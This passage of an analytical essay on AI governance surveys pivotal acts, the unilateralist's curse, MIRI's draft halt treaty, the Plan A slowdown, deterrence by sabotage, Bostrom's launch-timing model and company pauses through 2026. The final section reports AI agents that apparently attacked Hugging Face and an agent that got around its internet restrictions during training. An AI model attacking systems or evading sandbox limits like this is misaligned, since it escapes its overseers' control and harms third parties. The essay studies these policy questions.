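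In their model, *N* agents each consider an action that any one of them could take alone. All of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, let *p* be the chance that a given agent wrongly judges it worthwhile. When the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent acts is

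*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose ten actors could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a mistake, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that somebody acts. With twenty actors, that chance rises to about 64%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or especially careless and the average judgment is sound, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

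Real AI companies would not make independent errors, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all ten actors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful act would be 5% again. But consulting the others would then be useless, because they would all agree.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become less willing to act alone. The simplest of the methods they suggest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. This is awkward for a pivotal act, because the plan would be used against the people who most need to hear it.

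An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anybody. It should ask how good the act would be if everyone else who could do it had decided against it, since only then does its decision make a difference. In one version of the model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. The paper acknowledges that few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

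The remaining option is to defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote while still disagreeing with it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote requires deciding who takes part. Limiting it to those able to carry out the act excludes anyone who never developed the means because they thought the act was a bad idea. For a pivotal act, the voters might be the heads of a few AI companies, while the people whose computers they proposed to destroy would have no say. The paper raises both problems but does not resolve them.

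The curse is also a weaker objection when doing nothing would be fatal. The formula above applies to acts that are actually harmful. If a rival is about to release an AI that will kill everyone, even a very dangerous pivotal act might be better than waiting, and it would then help that many people could act alone. If each of ten actors has only a 20% chance of recognising that the act is necessary, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of them will, but less than a 1% chance that a majority will vote for it.

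An actor with good reason to think extinction is nearly certain unless it acts can accept a high risk of acting wrongly. An actor that puts the danger at 10% should worry much more that it is acting because it has overestimated the danger. But an actor cannot tell from its own confidence whether its reasons are good. "Everyone will die unless we act" is itself an estimate, and the actor most convinced of it may be the one that has made the largest error.

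The unilateralist's curse applies to building AGI as well. If ten companies could each release a superintelligence, the one most optimistic about its own alignment work decides for everyone. According to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, this is worse than random error, because AI founders and their investors have been "selected to be blind to difficulties". Opponents of pivotal acts therefore have a reason to oppose an open race too, and to want a collective decision that binds the most optimistic company. But if a treaty needs every country to join, the most sceptical country can block it, much as one permanent member can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

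### Whether an enforced moratorium is a pivotal act

An enforced worldwide moratorium on advanced AI would have the same purpose as burning all GPUs. Some people who favour pivotal acts say that such acts need not be unilateral, and that any moratorium effective enough to give researchers the time they need would count as a pivotal act. Others reply that enforcement that strong would take most governments by surprise, so it would be unilateral in practice even if one government backed it. On Critch's definition, the moratorium would be unilateral if one institution imposed it, but not if many states each adopted and enforced part of it.

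The change would be enormous whether governments or a company imposed it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty proposes to prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and to have members assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against countries that do not join. A company that imposed the same limit by sabotage would be carrying out a pivotal act of the kind Critch opposes. Yet he supports emergency powers to destroy hardware, provided that AI companies are not the ones planning to use them, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to enforce a ban. Critch and Yudkowsky disagree much more about whether a laboratory should ever impose such a change itself than about how large the change should be.

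Supporters of a treaty hope that most states would need little compulsion. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that any country that understood the threat would want to sign and help with enforcement, out of fear for its own citizens' lives. But some critics object to the amount of power involved. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes even a pause that governments enforce together, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. That objection still applies if states make the decision instead of a laboratory.

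## The case for compulsion by states

Three detailed proposals describe how governments might hold back dangerous AI projects with the powers they already have. Researchers at MIRI want a worldwide halt. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project want the United States and China to slow down together and agree on how capable AI may become. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect each power to hold the others back by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, without relying on any agreement.

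### A worldwide halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 their colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper argues that a halt would be justified even if governments doubt the book's conclusion and put the chance of extinction at only 10%, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

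The United States and China would lead the coalition, because they do most of the world's advanced AI development. Their governments would form an Executive Council, which other states could join later. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so it could change the rules quickly, but they want the rules to bind every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition could offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that still refused.

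Besides banning training runs above 10^24 operations, the draft would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to forbid training another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations and released in January 2025. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous AI, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

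A limit on operations would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Historically, they have needed about a third as much each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors, but allows work on particular applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if the research continued, ordinary home computers would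 eventually become dangerous, and monitoring those would be far more intrusive, if possible at all.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would then have to move any collection larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10^15 useful operations per second, sixteen would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore train a model without the required approval and go unnoticed, but training anything above the upper limit would be slow.

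Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

The research ban is harder to check, because a new algorithm can fit on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people who can do such research, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence by ordinary means. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

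Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If that failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, some of which involved bombing.

These measures might stop a small country, but they would work much less well against the United States or China, which would still have large numbers of chips. Either could leave the treaty and start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they preferred to let people keep using existing AI. They are optimistic that good verification and the will to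 enforce the rules would be enough. But enforcing the rules against a nuclear-armed superpower means risking war with it, and they give no reason in the draft's main text to expect either government to take that risk.

The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of proven success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project under international supervision. World leaders could also require solutions to unemployment and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Each added condition would make the halt easier to support but also harder to end. Scher and colleagues also accept that the halt might fail early. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the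 treaty to build a superintelligence themselves.

They acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that governments could abuse the new powers, though they expect an unrestrained race to carry a greater risk of tyranny.

They also think the halt has to begin soon. Once someone has trained a dangerous AI, governments would have to control who can run it and for what purpose, as well as controlling training, which would be much more invasive. They would also need these controls once an AI could do much of the research needed to build its successor, because it could find better algorithms that make up for the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues thought their design would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but expected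 it to become less so as AI improved. Since no government was willing to adopt it then, they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

### A managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it.

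The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains its premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story stipulates that American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries act as they plausibly would, which includes trying to get around the deal. The forecasters think China would agree because it has many of the same fears about AI and, being behind in the race, would be better off with an enforced tie.

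Both countries begin by declaring their computing power and stopping all new training runs while they negotiate. They then take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They also trace the existing chips, most of which are in data centres the size of small cities. The forecasters estimate that tracing would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country check that monitoring equipment is in place and that no one has tampered with it. Alexander expects this equipment to take another one or two years to develop.

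Companies that build the most advanced AI also have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. If one government dislikes what it sees, it can propose a ban. Companies keep the trained models themselves secret, because a hidden project could use a copy to do its own research, and terrorists could use one to design a biological weapon. Publishing the algorithms still helps a hidden project somewhat. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept this so that each country can see what the other is doing, whereas MIRI's draft would try to prevent the research.

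Once the system works, companies may train more capable AI up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop when the AI is roughly as capable as the greatest human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment. Other countries get access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. The plan compels the companies too, and its designers expect the leading ones to oppose it strongly.

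The main penalty for breaking the deal is the loss of computing power. In the story, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's machines are within easy reach of the other's armed forces. If the deal collapses, the Americans and Canadians move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips to keep the Americans from getting them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. It is meant to stop either country from building up an enormous stock of chips under the deal, then quitting and keeping the chips.

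Plan A ends around 2040 with people giving AIs final authority over such things as nuclear weapons, if they are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Humans would continue to make ordinary policy. A president could still run the country, but an aligned AI would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason. The AIs might keep this power to enforce peace permanently, even though the restrictions on AI development would be temporary.

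### Why slow down instead of stopping

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call a complete stop Plan S. They object to it mainly because treaties do not last. Alexander cites the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. Hidden chips and better algorithms would also make a halt harder to maintain over time. If a halt is likely to collapse, researchers should use the time to learn how to align more capable systems, which may require building some of them.

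State risks such as nuclear war would also continue during a halt. Alexander thinks these risks would eventually outweigh the benefits of further delay for alignment, but only after some decades.

A slowdown may also win support more easily than a halt. In the story, AI cures diseases and takes over most white-collar work during the 2030s, and the economy grows so fast that every citizen can receive a large dividend. Alexander expects this to satisfy many people who want rapid progress and would never accept a halt. The argument is weaker if AI is less transformative than the forecasters believe, because a slowdown would then have much less to offer, although there would also be less reason to worry.

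Kokotajlo and his colleagues would prefer Plan S if the deal would be stable and if building more capable AI early would add more danger than help. They would prefer Plan A if the deal would be unstable and more capable AI would be both safe and useful. They think even a well-designed halt could collapse within about a decade and start another race. They are fairly sympathetic to a version of Plan S that stops AI development for several years and then resumes it with a better plan, which is not very different from the pause that begins their own.

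Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about using AI to solve alignment. They argue that early systems may not be good enough, and that better ones would be more dangerous. They prefer to prepare for a long halt, because leaders could shorten it if alignment proved easier than expected.

The two plans would also fail differently. If a halt collapsed in 2036, rivals would start again from roughly the AI they had when the halt began. If Plan A collapsed that year, they would already have AI as capable as the best human experts. Plan A might have produced much more alignment research by then, but there would be much less time to use it before someone built a superintelligence. This is why destroying the data centres matters so much to Plan A.

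Thomas Larsen, one of its designers, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if scaling up quickly brings large benefits and both verification and the arrangements for destruction are reliable.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the arrangements for destroying the chips would be stable. A country doesn't need to fire first if it can hide its nuclear submarines and be sure that some will survive an attack, but it could not hide or protect a data centre in Mongolia. A government that feared a seizure might destroy the chips because of a false alarm, and its rival might attack early to capture them. Friedman also objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations and ignores their own interests. Canada, for instance, might not want to host machines that two superpowers would fight over.

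Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that a war after Plan A collapsed would be no worse than the war that AI might cause without the plan. On secret projects, they similarly point out that the leading companies already do much of their research in secret. These are fair answers to someone who prefers the present race, but not to someone who prefers a halt, which would not require either country to build its most valuable machines where the other could seize them.

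Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness about research but argues that the plan is incomplete. It explains in detail how each government would see what the other was doing, but not how they would make decisions. Suppose a new model has passed most of its safety tests, and China wants to raise the ceiling while the United States wants another year of testing. Both have the same information, but that doesn't settle who should give way. If either can veto an increase, the more cautious government effectively turns Plan A into a halt, and the other may decide to leave.

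The politics may be harder than the story suggests. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that most politicians do not think of AI as a race to superintelligence, and see no connection between AI safety and policy towards China. The commenter also thought the story should have considered that a government that did come to see AI this way might take over the AI companies. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will try Plan A, but not an objection to it as a goal, since it does not predict that American leaders will make the right choices.

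### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang later became chief AI officer at Meta. They argue that one country's attempt to build a superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not the developers keep control of the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let the developers' government dominate every other state. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, even if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

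Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state spies on the others' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any attempt at dominance. If the threat fails, it can covertly spoil a rival's training run and, if necessary, go on to physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in this position, since these states have the means and motive for sabotage, which is relatively easy. They note that governments have considered such measures before. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

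MAIM binds any state that might seek dominance, whether or not it has agreed to anything, which is its main attraction for those who think a treaty is unrealistic. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to track advanced chips and protect trained models, because the threat of sabotage would not deter terrorists.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly apt. A nuclear attack would bring destruction on the attacker, which is worse than almost anything it could hope to win. A state that attempts AI dominance mainly risks losing the project. Suppose it would gain *G* if the attempt succeeded and lose *C* if rivals sabotaged it, and let *s* be the chance of successful sabotage. If it cares only about its expected gain, the threat deters it when

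*s* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If the gain would be ten times the loss, rivals need at least a 91% chance of success. They have to detect the project, decide to act and carry out the sabotage. Even with an 80% chance at each stage, their overall chance would be only about 51%. Rivals could improve it by trying repeatedly, but they would have to find the project early. They could also increase *C* by threatening a wider war, but that makes a catastrophe more likely if deterrence fails.

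Critics have objected that MAIM has no clear red lines. A government needs to know what would provoke an attack in order to avoid it, but "a bid for dominance" could describe a huge new data centre, a breakthrough in algorithms, or a company's announcement that it plans to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several well-funded projects with that aim are already under way. They propose that governments publish escalation ladders, which set out in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also list defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" that no technical fix will solve once and for all.

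Detection is also difficult. A missile test is hard to hide, but a data centre training a dangerous AI can look much like one serving ordinary customers from the outside. For this reason, MIRI's draft would give inspectors physical access to the chips, which spies would not have. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres, which would help but would require some of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to work without.

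The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments begin with limited covert measures and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But the lower death toll might also make an attack more tempting. When sabotage is covert, engineers may not know whether an attack or a bug caused a training run to fail. Their government could then retaliate for an attack that never happened, or fail to recognise a real one as a warning.

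MAIM also sets no condition or date for ending the threats, and alignment researchers get only as much time as the threats happen to provide. Hendrycks and colleagues also encourage states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. If every power keeps improving its AI to just short of the red line, the final step to superintelligence will get shorter, and rivals will have less time to notice it and respond. MIRI's governance researchers consider a world that depends on threats of sabotage unacceptably dangerous. But their own treaty would also depend on such threats if diplomacy and sanctions failed, so a government that rejects all sabotage would have trouble enforcing a halt.

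### Where governments stood in December 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI risks but had not agreed to limit how capable AI could become. In September, President Trump had rejected a slowdown two days after Elon Musk and the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win, and that Congress was too divided to act without him.

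Later that month, when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. China calls it the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers that term for all AI. The Americans therefore don't necessarily mean AI much better than humans when they say "superintelligence".

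The incident channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which ones to tell each other about. He expected these to include an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

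In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency's more general account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

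These talks resemble the confidence-building measures that would begin MIRI's staged treaty. They are also close to what Friedman thinks is realistic, since he favours crisis hotlines and common tests for dangerous abilities. But MIRI wants such measures to lead to a halt, which the American government did not intend. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

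Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the wider competition and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition. On 16 November his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These limits are a form of compulsion, and a treaty might use similar ones against countries that refused to join. But the United States was using them to win the race, and they did not slow its own companies.

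Compulsion had more support within the United States. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the government to have the authority to halt development of any model that had become too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted Congress to bar companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using their newest models to train the next ones, because he feared that AI might begin to improve itself beyond human control. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. One Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wanted to go much further and ban superintelligence.

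The administration still preferred voluntary commitments. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported that by early December the administration's new Super Intelligence Force had met AI companies to discuss an independent board that would oversee their safety controls. Trump continued to say that AI development could not be slowed. Even if Congress gave the government the power Amodei wanted, using it would not stop projects in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would buy about six months unless China also agreed to stop or was forced to.

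## The case for continuing without compulsion

Anyone who wants to force a halt has to believe that waiting is safer than going ahead. Bostrom questions this in his 2026 paper on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, and he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Age and disease will kill most people now alive within a few decades, and an aligned superintelligence might cure both. He therefore rejects the popular comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, which a healthy player can decline to play. He compares it instead to an operation on a heart patient who will certainly die without it.

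### If only people now alive count

The argument depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who might be born later. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper without claiming that it is correct, and he sets aside stranger questions, such as the moral status of digital minds.

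He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

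(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Most of that high tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that AI would end ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. Bostrom told a reader on LessWrong that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching AI would raise life expectancy at any risk below that. He also says that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

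### How long to wait

Developers can also postpone the launch while researchers make it safer. The table shows the delays that maximise average life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest model. The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45% in the first year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
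| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it halves every year, a few years are enough. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for very little gain in safety, although in the model a long wait or no launch is better when the starting risk is high enough.

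In some cases, the best delay depends heavily on other assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. The simplest model favours an immediate launch. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a realistic aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. The risk can also remain high after the best delay. With all of these adjustments, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 8.4 years, after which developers would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

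Bostrom expects researchers to make their fastest progress just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the actual system, so he thinks that is the best time to pause. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. But if developers could also speed up the work, they would do better to build AGI at once, spend the 1.3 years studying it, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they would have by default.

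People would want different launch dates. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritises the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because the old and the ill have less time to wait and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. On this view, a government that enforces a long halt places the heaviest burden on people who will die before it ends.

### How a pause can backfire

In these models, a planner can simply choose the launch date. In practice, somebody has to bring about a delay, and Bostrom lists many ways the attempt could do harm.

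Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if nobody implements one. Governments might conclude that AI is strategically vital and race harder. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against critics and sideline their safety researchers. If no catastrophe followed, the public would be less likely to believe the next warning.

A weak or badly timed pause has other dangers. It might produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, covert programmes or the military, with less democratic oversight. Governments might accuse each other of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very rapidly once it ended. And if the pause came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

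A strong pause would require a strong system of control, which could move the world towards totalitarianism. The pause might also cause a recession, prolong other dangers that better AI could have reduced, or never end. Bostrom imagines officials who, being neither very old nor very sick, always have a personal reason to wait a little longer. Competition would normally end such delays, but a single dominant power or an international body would have no competitors.

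Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but does not estimate their chances. The length of the list proves little, since several of the harms exclude each other. For example, a pause with enough gaps that the work moves abroad is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban.

He also prefers some kinds of pause to others. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium carries more of the risks on his list, especially if it exempts national security. A tightly enforced international ban might avoid that exemption but would be the most likely to become permanent. He is more open to the United States and China suspending large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data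 centres are idle.

Bostrom's preferred pause is probably too short by his own calculations. He puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, while many of his scenarios favour pausing for more than a year. Pausing for longer than that lead would require competitors to agree to wait or someone to force them. His paper therefore supports an unrestrained race less than its critics fear. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

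### What the critics say he left out

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that this disclaimer is enough. He accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case for speed in a form that Bostrom can disown when challenged. Bostrom does state his assumptions clearly at the start of his paper and in its conclusion. But a commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery analogy and the slogan as if they showed that faster was better, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

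Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known argument for the opposite priority. It takes the impersonal view and argues that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because the future could be so large. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, a century's delay would take up one ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the chance of extinction by even slightly more than that. On the person-affecting view, nearly everyone who counts would die during that century.

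Most people's values probably fall somewhere between these views, and the results change quickly as one moves away from the person-affecting end. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper reran his simplest model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about another 1,000 years. Immediate launch was no longer optimal in any of the cases where it had been. The 10% is arbitrary, but it reflects only a modest concern for the future.

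Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found a large gap between selfish and collective interests. He was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and he worried that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept much more. If that is right, a developer who wants to live might still launch earlier than is good for everyone else.

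The simplest model also overstates how fast people die. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, so that everyone has an average of 40 more years to live. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites add up to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of about 8 billion. Most people die at old ages, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using a death rate of 0.9% to allow for the ageing of people now alive raises the best delay from eight months to nearly ten years.

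That result still depends on how fast the risk falls, which nobody has measured. At a starting risk of 50%, the delay in the table above ranges from zero to more than nine years, depending only on this rate. A government trying to justify a ten-year halt and a company trying to justify launching tomorrow would both need to know it.

A commenter also complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely doctors are to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would favour waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would expose them to no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now.

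Häggström's main objection is about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, though not of everyone, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, which Häggström thinks "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". In reply to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result. Coercion raises the same problem, because a laboratory that disabled its rivals' computers would not ask the world first, and an enforced treaty would bind countries that had never signed it.

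Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that people care mostly about those already alive, citing falling birth rates and research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But someone who cares little about distant descendants can still refuse Bostrom's gamble, because it also puts their own children at risk.

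The last objection is that Bostrom's model treats cases alike that may differ morally. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A commenter pointed out that the first calculation would then equally favour killing almost 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. The commenter thought Bostrom's gamble was worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same. Anyone who accepts this answer also has a reason to object to a violent intervention, which would kill some people directly to prevent deaths that somebody else's technology might cause.

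### Restraint by the companies themselves

The other argument against compulsion is that developers can slow down voluntarily when their systems look dangerous. This argument does not depend on curing old age. Developers know their systems better than any inspector does, and voluntary pauses do not require an international police force. The events of 2026 tested this argument.

The argument for continuing without compulsion suffered a setback in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would therefore continue development in a close race, when a pause would be most useful to everybody else.

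OpenAI paused some of its training in August, about a month after it found that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It announced a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the hold on that run ended on 28 August. The company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

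On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let in independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down on its own. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

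OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that OpenAI itself would judge.

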